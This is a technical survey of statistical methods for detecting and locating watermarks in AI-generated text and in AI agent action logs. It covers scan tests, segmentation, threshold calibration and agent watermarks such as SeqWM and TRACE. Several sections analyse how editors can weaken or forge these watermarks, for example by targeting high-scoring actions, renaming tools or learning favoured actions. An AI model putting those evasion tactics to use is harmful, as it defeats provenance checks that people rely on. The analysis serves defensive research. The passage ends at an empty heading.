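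*The Average Likelihood Ratio for Large-scale Multiple Testing and Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2011) compares the smallest detectable shift per observation when the shifted observations are scattered and when they are in a row. If fewer than about √n of the n observations are shifted, placing them in a row lowers this minimum by a factor of roughly the square root of their number. For 50 tokens that survive rewriting, the factor is about seven.

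The plain scan needs a stronger signal than necessary to detect long blocks, because it applies the same threshold to all lengths even though a text has room for only a few separate long blocks. *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio* (Chan and Walther, 2011) shows that the best threshold for a block that fills a share s of the text is about √(2 ln(1/s)). For a block that fills a tenth of a 10,000-token text, that is 2.15, and the plain scan needs a signal twice as strong. A scan can avoid most of this excess by using lower thresholds for longer blocks.

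Watermark scores are not normally distributed. Aaronson's score, for example, has a heavier upper tail than a normal score, so short blocks produce high totals more often. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) recommends replacing each block's standardised sum with √(2 ln LR), where LR is the block's likelihood ratio. This quantity is approximately normal, so the thresholds for normal scores still apply.

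### Finding the watermarked passages

A scan that detects an intact block also shows roughly where it is. Segmentation methods estimate where each watermarked passage starts and ends.

*Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2024) converts the text into a sequence of p-values and looks for points where they change from uniformly distributed to mostly low, or back. The paper proves that the estimated position of a single change converges to the true position as the text gets longer. A follow-up, *Adaptive Testing for Segmenting Watermarked Texts From Language Models* (2025), illustrates the method on a 500-token text with watermarks in tokens 101–200 and 301–400. The method places all four changes within a few words of their true positions.

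Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, instead treat each watermarked passage as a temporary rise in the average score. Their method, WISER, has four steps:

1. Divide the text into blocks of about √n tokens, and keep those whose total exceeds what the highest block in a human text would usually reach.
2. Join neighbouring blocks and discard very short runs, which are probably due to chance.
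3. Extend each remaining run slightly at both ends.
4. Within each run, choose the start and end that leave the least evidence of a watermark outside the passage.

The last step subtracts a small buffer from every score. Human tokens outside the passage then lower the total on average, while watermarked tokens raise it. Making the passage too long or too short therefore lowers the total.

Bonnerjee and colleagues prove that, for long texts, WISER finds the right number of watermarked passages with high probability, and that the number of tokens it misplaces stays bounded as the text grows. The theorem requires the passages and the gaps between them to grow with the text's length, n. In simulations with three passages, WISER began to count them correctly once the gaps reached about √n tokens, or 50 in a text of 2,500. The theorem also assumes that every watermarked token's average score exceeds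 that of human text by at least a fixed amount, so it does not cover stretches where the model is nearly certain of the next word.

One test of WISER used 2,500-token texts from six language models, each text containing five passages watermarked with the Gumbel-max method. Overlap was measured as the number of tokens in both the true and the estimated passage divided by the number in either. WISER's overlap was between 0.94 and 0.97, compared with 0.38 to 0.46 for the p-value method and 0.65 to 0.87 for the adaptive online locator (AOL). *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024), which introduced AOL, reported an overlap within that range, 0.80, for texts with several watermarked passages.

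Edits can also fall inside a surviving passage. With a five-token window and random edits to 10% of the passage's tokens, the passage must be about 3.5 times as long to be equally detectable, roughly 200 tokens instead of 57.

Edits can do more damage to scores that an editor can push in either direction, as in unwatermarked text. *Offline Change Detection under Contamination* (Bhatt, Fang and Li, 2022) studies a scan that compares the averages of neighbouring windows after limiting each observation's influence, much as clipping does. The scan finds the right number of changes in long records if the editor alters at most a fixed share of every sufficiently long window. The guarantee does not cover an editor who reads the whole record and places edits to hide a boundary. It is also weak for small shifts. In the example with a shift of 1, if the editor can alter 5% of each window, the guarantee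 only limits the error in each average to about 0.53, so the errors in two neighbouring windows could together hide the shift.

### Detectable but not locatable

When the intact tokens are scattered, a detector can reliably detect a watermark without being able to identify any of them. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) derive the limits for Gumbel-max in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*. As before, the surviving fraction is λ = n^(−p) and the randomness of a token is Δ = n^(−q). They add a third quantity, the number of unlikely options at each position, which grows as n^a.

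If the unlikely options share the probability Δ about equally, the model picks one only when its score is within roughly Δ/n^a of 1. Ignoring constants, this top band contains

nλΔ = n^(1−p−q) intact scores and nΔ/n^a = n^(1−q−a) spoiled ones.

Detection requires the number of intact scores to grow and to exceed the random variation in the spoiled scores, which is the square root of the number of spoiled scores. This gives the conditions p + q < 1 and 2p + q < 1 + a. With a = 0, they reduce to the earlier boundary for a fixed vocabulary. A larger a explains why fewer than √n intact scores can be enough when the model has many options.

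Locating tokens requires more intact scores than spoiled ones. The ratio of intact to spoiled scores is n^(a−p), so p must be below a. As before, p + q must also be below 1. Blanchet and colleagues prove that, apart from some boundary cases, these conditions are exact for methods that judge each position by its own score. They count a method as successful if it flags at least one token while the share of false flags goes to zero.

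In a 10,000-token text with λ = 10% and Δ = 16%, if the model has ten unlikely options at each position, the top band holds about 158 intact scores and 158 spoiled ones. The excess over human text is more than 12 standard deviations, so detection is nearly certain, but half the flags are wrong. With 100 unlikely options, only 16 spoiled scores fall in the band, and about 9% of the flags are wrong.

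No method of this kind can find nearly all the intact tokens while keeping false positives rare, because at many positions the model wrote its most likely token, and the scores there look much like those for human text.

Blanchet and colleagues also propose a practical method, SPOT, which flags every token whose p-value is below a cut-off c. Spoiled tokens with p-values below c should make up a share (1 − λ)c of the whole text. Dividing this by the observed share of tokens below c estimates the fraction of flags that are false, and SPOT uses the largest c that keeps this estimate under a target.

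They tested it on 400-token texts from OPT-1.3B, using a three-token window and randomly replacing 10% to 40% of the tokens. They tuned every method to flag at most 5% of the spoiled tokens. At a temperature of 1, SPOT found 43% of the intact tokens, WISER 20% and AOL 3%. At 0.5, where the text is more predictable, the figures were 12%, 9% and 4%, little better than flagging tokens at random. WISER's overlap at a temperature of 1 was 0.14, far below its results on whole passages, though the texts containing those passages were also much longer.

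Even SPOT's best results are a poor basis for accusing someone of copying particular words. Substituting 25% of the tokens leaves about 127 of the 400 scores intact. SPOT would flag about 55 of those and 14 spoiled ones, so a fifth of its flags would be wrong. At 40% substitution, more than two-fifths of its flags would be wrong.

### Edited sentences in unwatermarked text

*An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (Kashtan and Kipnis, 2024) describes a test for finding a few human sentences in an unwatermarked article that a model mostly wrote. The null hypothesis is that the model wrote every sentence, so a false positive is an unedited model article flagged as edited.

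The method measures each sentence's average surprise under a scoring model and compares it with that of sentences of the same length from the suspected generator. An unusually surprising sentence gets a low p-value. The method leaves out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer, because their scores are uninformative, and uses only the first 50 tokens of long ones. Higher criticism, a test that searches for the clearest excess of low p-values, then combines the p-values. If the test detects edits, the p-value cut-off with the clearest excess also determines which sentences to report as suspicious.

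Higher criticism doesn't depend on the order of the p-values, so edited sentences count equally whether they are scattered or adjacent. How the edits are distributed within sentences does matter. Replacing one word in a 20-word sentence shifts the sentence's average surprise by only a twentieth of the change in that word's own surprise, apart from the effect on later words.

Kashtan and Kipnis first inserted human sentences into model-written articles on the same topics. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the test had some power in articles of 50 sentences when 10% of the sentences were human, and the power generally rose with length and with the share of human sentences. They then had a person edit 18 biographies written by ChatGPT, changing 10% to 29% of the sentences. The test statistic rose in all 18. With Phi-2 as the scoring model, the test flagged 12 of the edited biographies but also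 three of the unedited ones. With GPT-2, it flagged six of the edited biographies and none of the unedited ones. The thresholds came from simulations that assumed that sentences were independent, and 18 biographies are too few to establish the actual false-positive rate.

Their theory roughly predicts how many edited sentences a test needs. In a text of n sentences, if each edit shifts a sentence's score by √(2r ln n) standard deviations, with r up to 1/4, the number must exceed roughly n^(1/2−r). For 100 sentences, that is about ten when the shifts are very faint and about three when they are 1.5 standard deviations.

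MIXDETECT, a word-by-word classifier by Bao and colleagues, handles the opposite case, in which a model has edited a human draft. To make training labels, they align each draft with its edited version and mark every word as kept, substituted or inserted. Once trained, the classifier takes only the edited text as input.

The classifier scored an edited word higher than an unedited one 88.5% of the time across the whole test set. Average precision, which is higher when edited words rank first, was 0.835 when all words were ranked together but only 0.679 when computed within each text and then averaged. So some of the classifier's success probably comes from distinguishing heavily edited texts from lightly edited ones, which is less useful for finding the edits within a text. The classifier also cannot locate cuts, because deleted words leave nothing to label.

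### Estimating how much of the watermark survives

Whether the surviving fraction λ can be estimated depends on the watermark. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) shows that λ cannot in general be estimated for green-red watermarks. These use the key to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens at each step and make the green ones more likely. The detector records only whether each token is green.

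Suppose half the vocabulary is green, and 60% of the tokens in a long text are green. If intact tokens are always green, then λ, the share of tokens left intact, is 20%. If intact tokens are green 70% of the time, λ is 50%, and if they are green 60% of the time, λ is 100%. The green rate of intact tokens depends on the model's probabilities, which the checker doesn't know. All three cases produce the same pattern of green and red, so the checker can't tell them apart even with a longer text. The checker can still conclude that λ is at least 20%, because the green rate of intact tokens can't exceed 100%.

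Gumbel-max scores are continuous, and very low ones almost always come from spoiled tokens. In the three-word language, 10% of spoiled scores fall below 0.1, compared with only 1.3% of intact ones. If 5% of a text's scores are below 0.1, assuming they all come from spoiled tokens gives λ = 1 − 5/10 = 50%. Allowing for the few low intact scores raises the estimate to 57.5%. A lower cut-off would reduce the error from this assumption but leave fewer scores to count.

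Li, Wen and colleagues' best estimator weights every score instead of using one cut-off. It needs a sample of fully watermarked text from a similar model. Its error falls as 1/√n, and they prove that no estimator based on the scores can beat it by more than a constant factor, provided that the sample is representative. The table gives average errors in percentage points for OPT-1.3B on news text. The first two rows mix watermarked and ordinary tokens, and the others edit fully watermarked text generated at a temperature of 1. The last column averages AOL's token-by-token decisions.

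| Text | One low cut-off | Weighted scores | Average of located tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, temperature 1 | 6.5 | 0.4 | 25.4 |
| Mixed, temperature 0.7 | 7.7 | 3.9 | 12.3 |
| Substitutions | 5.6 | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Insertions | 7.0 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| Deletions | 3.8 | 6.6 | 17.0 |

The smallest errors appear to come from pooling the scores of 500 documents. A single document of 500 tokens would give a much rougher estimate. In the three-word language with half the scores intact, for example, counting the scores below 0.5 gives an estimate with a standard error of about 7.6 points.

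### Choosing between a verdict, a share and a location

Li, Wen and colleagues suggest that a rule might allow 10% AI-generated content in a legal brief and 50% in homework. A verdict on the whole text cannot enforce such a rule, because the detector can flag a long document even if only a small share of its tokens is intact. A monitor should instead report that share if the watermark has continuous scores and the text is long enough for a useful margin of error.

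The monitor also has to report that the share counts intact scores, not untouched words. With a five-token window, a surviving share of 53% could come from evenly spaced edits to 8% of the tokens, random edits to 10%, or one continuous rewritten passage covering about 47% of them. Converting a surviving share into an amount of rewriting therefore requires knowing how the intact scores are arranged.

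When a scan finds a long intact passage, the monitor should report its location, especially if people wrote most of the document. A reviewer can then ask the author about that passage. If only scattered signals survive, they may support a verdict that the model contributed to the text, but individual flagged words are too unreliable to attribute to the model.

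## How much of an AI agent's action log can be altered before its origin is lost?

A text of several hundred tokens can lose most of its watermarked scores and still have enough left to test for the watermark. An agent's log can lose far fewer because it records decisions, and a task may need only a few of them.

A text watermark doesn't help trace the origin of an action log. The model writes tokens when it calls a tool, but the log keeps only the call, its arguments and the reply. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% of which show outsiders only the actions. A text watermark also works by biasing individual tokens, which affects how the model words a call much more than which tool it picks.

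The watermark therefore has to affect the choice of action, but agents make few such choices per task. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.4 usable decisions per task on ToolBench, a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling web services, and 23 to 25 on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. In many decisions, only one tool fits, so pushing the agent toward a different action damages its work. In the paper's tests, a green-red watermark on actions lowered the success rate on one set of ALFWorld tasks from 82.4% to 74.3%.

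### A key that depends on recent actions

Agent Guide, an agent watermark from 2025, derives its key from the step number. SeqWM, which An and colleagues introduced in May 2026, uses the last w actions instead:

1. From the secret key and the last w actions, the system draws m random subsets of the available actions. Each subset is a channel.
2. It raises the probability of each action according to how many of the subsets contain it.
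3. The detector moves along the log, recomputes the subsets from each run of w actions, and counts how many contain the next action.

The detector compares the total with totals under random keys. By default, w is 3 and m is 8.

Deleting an action spoils at most w + 1 scores per channel, because the action was the outcome of one decision and helped determine the subsets for at most w later ones. With the default settings, this is at most 32 scores in total.

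A detector that relies on step numbers loses far more. After the first deletion, it compares every later action with the subset for the wrong step. If someone deletes d of T actions at random, an average of (T − d)/(d + 1) actions come before the first gap. In a log of 100 actions, five deletions leave about 16 of the remaining 95 correctly aligned, and 20 deletions leave about four of 80.

SeqWM's worst-case bound gives no guarantee once deletions exceed 25% of the log, because at w = 3 each deletion can spoil four scores per channel. Deleting every fourth action reaches the bound, since no four consecutive actions of the original log then remain together. Random deletion does less damage, because a remaining action still follows its original three predecessors with probability (1 − ε)³, where ε is the deleted share. This probability is 42% at 25% deletion and 12.5% at 50%.

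An and colleagues randomly deleted up to half of the actions in logs from ToolBench, ALFWorld and OASIS, a simulated social network. SeqWM's detection rate stayed nearly perfect at low deletion rates and then declined gradually, while Agent Guide's collapsed after a few deletions. The curves therefore follow the calculation for random deletions, not the worst case.

However, these tests used a lot of evidence. The score gaps that An and colleagues predict from their formula correspond to at least 386 scored actions on ToolBench and 697 on ALFWorld. In *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Rahaman, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead tested single ALFWorld logs, averaging about 48 steps. They applied the same watermark with different kinds of key, removed 30% of the steps, and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

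| What the key depends on | Keys still correct | Logs detected, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Last three actions, as in SeqWM | 36.0% | 2 |
| Last action only | 70.5% | 14 |
| Type of the last three observations, and a session number | 67.7% | 18 |
| Step number in the original log | 100% | 43 |

The first two rows are close to the 34% and 70% that the formula predicts. A test needs about 8.5 times as many remaining actions as it would without deletions when 34% of the scores are intact, and about twice as many when 70% are. The result in the last row depends on the log still showing the original step numbers. When Rahaman and colleagues renumbered the steps, all of those keys were wrong.

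SeqWM also obtains evidence from decisions that offer little choice, but it distorts the agent's choices to do so. In An and colleagues' experiments, the system raises every action's probability to at least 0.2 before it applies the bias, then rescales. If an agent with ten options would pick one of them 91% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, this floor alone would cut the preferred action's share to about 34%. An and colleagues report that the agents remain useful, but this setting would be a poor choice wherever a wrong action is hard to undo.

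### Two watermarks in one log

TRACE, published in July 2026, is designed for a dispute with a reseller who stores the logs and can edit them before anyone checks their origin. It marks each decision in two ways.

The first channel watermarks the agent's choice of action. It uses Gumbel-max sampling to choose from the available actions, with a key that depends on the records of the previous decision. The agent's action probabilities don't change. Each action's score is −log(1 − Y), as in Aaronson's test, so unwatermarked decisions score 1 on average.

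The second channel puts the watermark in the number of records that follow each decision. The key, the task's identifier and the decision's position determine whether that number should be one or two. If it should be two, the system adds a record that calls no tool and gives the agent no new information. An unwatermarked log matches the required number half the time at best, so 30 matches in 30 decisions would occur by chance about once in a billion logs. On ALFWorld, the channel adds 11 to 12 records per task, and the agent's success rate is about the same as without a watermark.

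### Each decision's signal is worth at least half its entropy

Gao and colleagues prove that the expected score of a watermarked decision satisfies

E[score] ≥ 1 + H/2,

where H is the entropy of the agent's choice in natural units. The excess over an unwatermarked decision is therefore at least half the entropy.

The proof works one action at a time. An action chosen with probability 1/k has an expected score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is at least 1 + ½ ln k. A similar formula covers other probabilities. The action's surprise is ln k, and entropy is average surprise, so averaging over the actions gives the bound.

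| Decision | Entropy | Guaranteed excess | Exact excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possible action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two actions, 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Four equally likely actions | 1.39 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

At a 1% false-positive rate and 90% power, the test needs about 15 decisions if each is among four equally likely actions, but well over 200 if each is between two actions with probabilities of 90% and 10%. An unedited ToolBench log has one or two decisions, so it is too short for the test in either case.

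### Deleted replies and replaced actions

Gao and colleagues pooled more than 100 ToolBench logs per test and edited them in two ways. For deletion, they removed replies and other observations at random but kept every decision. For rewriting, they used a language model to replace recorded actions with other plausible ones from the same list. The table gives the number of standard deviations by which each score exceeded its unwatermarked average. AgentMark, from January 2026, hides a multi-bit identifier in the agent's choices and uses an erasure code to recover it from partial logs.

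| Edit | TRACE, choice of action | TRACE, number of records | Green-red on actions | AgentMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.34 | 14.34 | 7.09 | 15.85 |
| 70% of observations deleted | 4.06 | Below 2 | 2.80 | 8.67 |
| 60% of decisions rewritten | Below 0 | 14.34 | 1.33 | 1.47 |
| All decisions rewritten | −3.51 | 14.34 | 0.29 | −4.04 |

When 70% of observations are deleted, the theory guarantees that at least 9% of the action signal survives, and the measured score kept 36% of its original value. These figures don't extend to deleted actions, because removing a whole step also removes its evidence, while a missing observation only changes the key for the next decision. Rahaman and colleagues' test removed whole steps, so it is closer to the case of an incomplete log.

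Rewriting pushes TRACE's action score below the unwatermarked average because the replacement actions tend to have low scores. Without a watermark, every available action has an average score of 1. The watermark tends to choose actions with high scores, so the others must average less than 1. With two equally likely actions, the chosen one averages 1.5 and the other 0.5. Each replacement then cancels the excess over 1 from one intact decision, and the expected total excess reaches zero when half the decisions have been replaced. With four equally likely actions, the chosen one averages 2.08 and the others 0.64, and the excess reaches zero at 75%. In the experiment, it reached zero at about 50%.

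The dilution model for text ignores this effect, which is usually small there. A replacement word that had a 1% chance of being chosen would average 0.96, close enough to 1 to treat as noise. An agent has far fewer plausible actions to choose from, so an editor without the key can do more than dilute the signal.

Once the average is negative, adding logs only makes the score more negative. A test that also flagged unusually low scores might recover some cases, but a low score is poor evidence of tampering. When Gao and colleagues scored ALFWorld logs with the wrong key, the action channel averaged −4.53 on one set of tasks. The test would also fail where the excess is near zero.

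The record-count score stayed at 14.34 because this kind of rewriting never adds or removes a record, but it fell below 2 at around 50% deletion. When both kinds of edit were combined, the stronger channel's score stayed above 2 except when the editor deleted 70% of the observations and rewrote at least 60% of the decisions, or deleted 50% and rewrote 80%.

A verifier can rely on these guarantees only if they can learn, from a source the reseller cannot edit, which actions were available at each step and which task the log belongs to.

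### How many decisions must an editor alter?

Gao and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the damage needed to silence the action channel. Suppose a log has m decisions, each with entropy at least h, and the editor spoils the scores of a of them. The other m − a decisions still average at least 1 + h/2, and no score can be negative. The expected total is therefore at least (m − a)(1 + h/2). To bring the expected result down to θ standard deviations, the editor must spoil at least

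a ≥ [h/(2 + h)] × m − θ√m

decisions.

With four equally likely actions, h is ln 4, or 1.386, and h/(2 + h) is 0.409. In a log of 100 decisions, the editor must therefore spoil the scores of at least 41 to reduce the expected result to zero. For a threshold of two standard deviations, the formula subtracts 20 and gives 21, but an earlier line of the same proof gives a tighter bound of 30. One edit can spoil two scores, the decision's own and the next one's, so by that bound the editor needs at least 15 edits.

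The actual number is higher, because the proof counts every spoiled decision as zero. Replacing about 48 actions at random in such a log would lower the expected result to two standard deviations.

The limit applies only if the editor ignores the scores when choosing which actions to change. An adaptive editor can remove the signal with fewer edits, even without the key, because improbable actions tend to have the highest scores. Suppose every decision has two options, with probabilities of 99% and 1%. The entropy is 0.056, so by the theorem an editor who ignores the scores must spoil at least 2.7% of a long log to remove the expected signal. But an editor who changes only the 1% of decisions with the unlikely outcome leaves a log that shows the same action every time and contains no evidence from the first channel. Gao and colleagues leave open how many edits an adaptive editor needs in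 general.

An attacker who can estimate well how likely each of an agent's actions was could partly make up for not having the key, which was needed to target the strongest watermark signals in text. The random-editing results above may therefore overstate how robust the agent watermark is.

### Renamed tools and rearranged steps

A reseller may also rename the tools, which changes every action name in the log but not what the agent did. Keys based on exact action names then stop matching. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026) groups actions by meaning and applies a SeqWM-like watermark to the groups. Across five models, this raised the detection rate on renamed logs from 5–17% to 49–66%.

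Rahaman and colleagues propose AgentAnchor, a watermark that encodes one of 256 owner identifiers. Its keys are based on the type of recent observations and a number unique to each session. The table shows how often it detected a named owner in a single ALFWorld log and how often it picked out the right identifier from a pool of five logs, both at the 0.1% significance level.

| Edit | Single logs detected, out of 50 | Pools identified correctly, out of 10 |
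|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 10 |
| 30% of steps removed | 13 | 8 |
| Second half removed | 33 | 10 |
| 20% of steps inserted | 32 | 10 |
| 30% of actions replaced | 28 | 10 |
| Steps in random order | 3 | 1 |
| Actions renamed | 0 | 0 |

As with text, removing half the log in one piece did less harm than removing 30% of it in scattered places.

Including a session number in the watermark's key protects against false accusations. If the key is the same whenever a situation recurs, someone who sees enough logs can learn which actions the watermark favours and edit another agent's log to match. After simulated forgers observed 200 logs, the detector accepted 9 of their 50 edited logs as watermarked when the key used the last three actions, 41 when it used observations without a session number, and 1 when it included the session number. Reusing a session number removes this protection.

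The watermarks are hard to rank across studies. In An and colleagues' tests, AgentMark's score on unedited logs never exceeded 1.34 standard deviations, while Gao and colleagues measured 15.85. An and colleagues note that AgentMark was not designed for their yes-or-no test, so the difference probably comes more from the scoring than from the watermark.

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) presents a way to detect whether a model was trained on stolen logs. The method adds actions to the logs, and a model trained on them later reproduces those actions. Detection AUROC averaged 0.943 across three kinds of agent, and stayed above 0.85 when the logs were filtered, paraphrased or summarised. These figures are based on the trained model's behaviour, so they don't show whether an individual log can still be traced to its origin after editing.

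### Pooling short logs

An operator often has many logs from the same service. As with longer texts, the evidence grows faster than the random variation as logs are combined, so 25 logs together give a score five times as many standard deviations high as one log does.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, Gao and colleagues measured how often each method detected unedited ToolBench logs.

| Method | One log | Ten logs | Fifty logs |
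|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, choice of action | 8.0% | 61.8% | 100% |
| TRACE, number of records | 8.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Green-red on actions | 3.0% | 56.3% | 100% |
| AgentMark | 13.0% | 100% | 100% |

From a single ALFWorld log, TRACE reached 87% to 94% with the action channel and 85% to 86% with the record count.

Gao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of decisions needed, which grows as 1/h², where h is the entropy. If each decision has four equally likely actions, the formula guarantees 90% power at a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations after 95 decisions, or about 68 ToolBench logs. This is several times the 15 decisions estimated above because the proof uses a very general inequality. The dependence on entropy matters more in practice, since halving the entropy quadruples the number of decisions needed for the guarantee.

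Pooling assumes all the logs have the same origin. If only some come from the watermarked agent, the others dilute the evidence just as spoiled scores do. Repeated tasks also add less evidence than different ones, because they produce repeated scores, which TRACE's detector counts only once.

Pooling more logs can offset edits that leave some positive signal. With 30% of steps missing, AgentAnchor identified the owner from none of the single logs but from eight of ten pools. Pooling recovered nothing from the renamed logs, where every key or action label that the test relied on had changed.

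### Logs without a watermark

Models can also be identified from their ordinary habits. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents six small test tasks and recorded how they checked their changes, recovered from failures and handled a test that contradicted the instructions. Choosing among 24 known models, their method named the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the software that ran the agent. When models outside the known set could appear, it correctly accepted 71% to 76% of the known models and wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of the others.

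In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) instead gave agents strings that are hard to copy exactly into a tool call, and recorded how the agents fixed the resulting errors. Accuracy in identifying the model from among six rose from 65.2% with one test string to 92.8% with ten and 96.0% with 50, so longer tests help here too.

Both studies tested disguises, but neither altered part of a recorded action log. Wang and colleagues reworded the agents' final answers and used instructions meant to hide the model's identity. The instructions lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 91.7% in one setting and left it at 100% in another. Wang and colleagues assume that the verifier records the actions on a trusted computer. Zhao and colleagues varied the prompts and the temperature. The measured tolerances for deletion and replacement therefore apply only to watermarked agents.

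When Zhao and colleagues counted the repair actions but ignored their order, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 77.0%. This is indirect evidence of what editing could remove. Scrambling only the order would leave the counts intact, while deleting or replacing actions would change the counts as well.

In theory, the boundary for unwatermarked text also applies to actions, but calculating it would require each model's action probabilities, which neither study estimates. Even without deliberate editing, a log can be a mixture of two sources, as in Huber's formula, if a service sends some steps of a task to a second model. Wang and colleagues leave the identification of such mixed logs to future work.

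## How should the threshold change with length?

Pooling logs or collecting a longer text adds evidence but also adds chance variation to the total score. The threshold has to allow for that variation, so a threshold that suits 200 words is wrong for 50 or 2,000, even for unedited text.

### A margin that grows as the square root of length

Suppose a detector clips every token's score to lie between a and b, and human text averages μ₀ per token. Over n tokens, human text then totals nμ₀ on average. If the scores are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the total exceeds this average by t or more to

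exp(−2t² / (n(b − a)²)).

Setting this limit equal to the false-positive rate α and solving for t gives the threshold

nμ₀ + (b − a)√(n ln(1/α)/2).

Dividing the total cutoff by n gives the cutoff per token, μ₀ + (b − a)√(ln(1/α)/(2n)). The margin above μ₀ shrinks as 1/√n, so a text four times as long needs half the margin per token. If human writers have different average scores, μ₀ must be the highest average of any writer the detector has to protect from false positives.

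In the three-word language, the clipped test for 10% rewriting just counts As. Scoring each A as 1 and every other word as 0 gives a = 0, b = 1 and μ₀ = 0.5. The table shows the share of As required for the detector to flag a text at α = 1%.

| Words | Guaranteed cutoff | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65.2% | 61.6% |
| 400 | 57.6% | 55.8% |
| 2,000 | 53.4% | 52.6% |
| 10,000 | 51.5% | 51.2% |

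The guaranteed cutoff is higher because Hoeffding's inequality covers every distribution of scores within the range. With the rare word D in the language, the ordinary log likelihood ratio runs from −6.9 to 0.18. Clipping it at a floor of −0.69 cuts both the range and the margin to an eighth.

### Edits to model text reduce power

The threshold formula does not depend on the model, so when only model text contains edits, as Li and colleagues assume, editing changes neither the threshold nor the false-positive rate. The edits reduce power because they can lower the average score of model text from μ₁ to (1 − ε)μ₁ + εa.

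For example, the counting test has 90% power on unedited texts of 320 words. If an editor replaces 5% of the words in the worst way, power at that length falls to 57%, and at 10% it falls to about 18%. To restore the power, the operator needs a longer text. With the edited average in place of μ₁, the minimum-length formula for independent scores becomes

n = [(z₁₋α σ₀ + z₁₋β σ₁) / ((1 − ε)μ₁ + εa − μ₀)]²,

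where σ₁ now refers to edited model text. The table applies this to the counting test, with α = 1% and a power of 90%.

| Words rewritten | Share of As left | Words needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 320 |
| 5% | 57% | 660 |
| 10% | 54% | 2,030 |
| 15% | 51% | 32,500 |
| 16.7% | 50% | No length is enough |

The ordinary likelihood-ratio test would need only about 160 words for unedited text. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the averages, which is 0.6 × (1/6 − ε), so it grows without limit as ε approaches the boundary at 1/6. An operator who requires the guaranteed cutoff and a similar guarantee for power needs roughly twice the length, or about 4,200 words at 10% rewriting.

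Dilution of a watermark has no such boundary. Suppose an intact token scores one standard deviation above a human one, and a share λ of the tokens is intact. The average total is then λn above the human average, while the chance variation is √n, so the same targets require

n = (2.33 + 1.28)² / λ², or about 13/λ².

The required length is about 325 tokens at λ = 20% and 1,300 at λ = 10%. With a five-token window and a fraction ε of the tokens edited at random, λ is (1 − ε)⁶, so the required length grows as 1/(1 − ε)¹². Editing 20% of the tokens multiplies it by about 15, and editing 30% by about 72.

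### Edits to human text raise the threshold

If a share ε₀ of human words may come from any source, the worst replacements all score b. The human average rises to μ₀ + ε₀(b − μ₀), and the threshold becomes

nμ₀ + nε₀(b − μ₀) + (b − a)√(n ln(1/α)/2).

The new term grows in proportion to n, so the cutoff per token never returns to μ₀. An editor who can choose which words to replace can do more damage, so the term can be as large as nε₀(b − a).

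Leaving this term out does the most harm on long texts. Suppose edits replace 2% of the words in human texts with As, raising the share of As from 50% to 51%. A detector set to flag 1% of unedited human texts would flag 1.7% of these edited texts at 100 words, 7.6% at 2,000 words and 95% at 40,000. The rate rises because the margin for chance shrinks with length while the shift in the average stays the same.

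Including the term reduces the detector's power. The cutoff for very long texts rises to 51%, so the detector now fails when the editor rewrites 15% of the model's words, compared with 16.7% before. When the editor rewrites 10%, the length needed for detection rises from 2,030 words to about 3,600.

### A cutoff borrowed from another length

Many detectors apply one cutoff to the average score of every text. Janga and Zhan derive what happens if the operator sets that cutoff at length n₀ and uses it at length n. If the human average is the same at both lengths, the false-positive rate is

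1 − Φ(z₁₋α √(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 1% at the original length becomes 5% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter.

On real text, the average score of human passages may also change with length. The average Binoculars score stayed flat, and a cutoff set to flag 5% of human passages at 200 tokens flagged 29.4% at 10 tokens. The average log likelihood fell from −3.46 at 200 tokens to −5.48 at 10, because a scoring model predicts words less well with little context. A cutoff set the same way therefore flagged only 1% of short human passages, but the detector also caught less model-generated text.

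The remedy is to calibrate the threshold at each length. The operator collects m human texts of about the same length, sorts their scores, and uses the score in position (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. If the new text is exchangeable with the sample, meaning that it could equally well have been one of the sampled texts, the false-positive rate is at most α. This holds without a normal approximation or independence between tokens. *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) applies the method within length intervals. Janga and Zhan found that an interval from 10 to 100 tokens was too wide for Binoculars, with false-positive rates from 10.6% at the short end to 1.4% at the long end. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average rate to about 5%.

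The rate varies around that average, both between calibration samples and between kinds of text. In most cases, the rate from a single calibration sample was within about 1.7 points of 5%. The guarantee also applies only to the mixture of texts in the sample. With 50-token passages, the pooled log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of human Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news passages.

### Tests that search for the largest excess

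The threshold for the goodness-of-fit test for watermarks should barely rise with text length n. For the higher-criticism version, Li, Ruan and colleagues use a threshold that grows as √(2 log log n). The statistic already scales each excess by its chance variation, so the threshold only has to account for the search over cut-offs. The threshold for a scan over passages grows faster, as √(2 ln n).

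Editing watermarked text does not change this threshold, just as it does not change the threshold for the sum. The statistic approaches the log log formula very slowly, so Li, Ruan and colleagues set the threshold by simulation.

Truncation matters more as α gets smaller. Without it, lowering α from 1% to 0.1% would raise the threshold from about 10 to about 32. For a sum of clipped scores, the same change in α raises the margin by less than 25%.

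### Screening many documents

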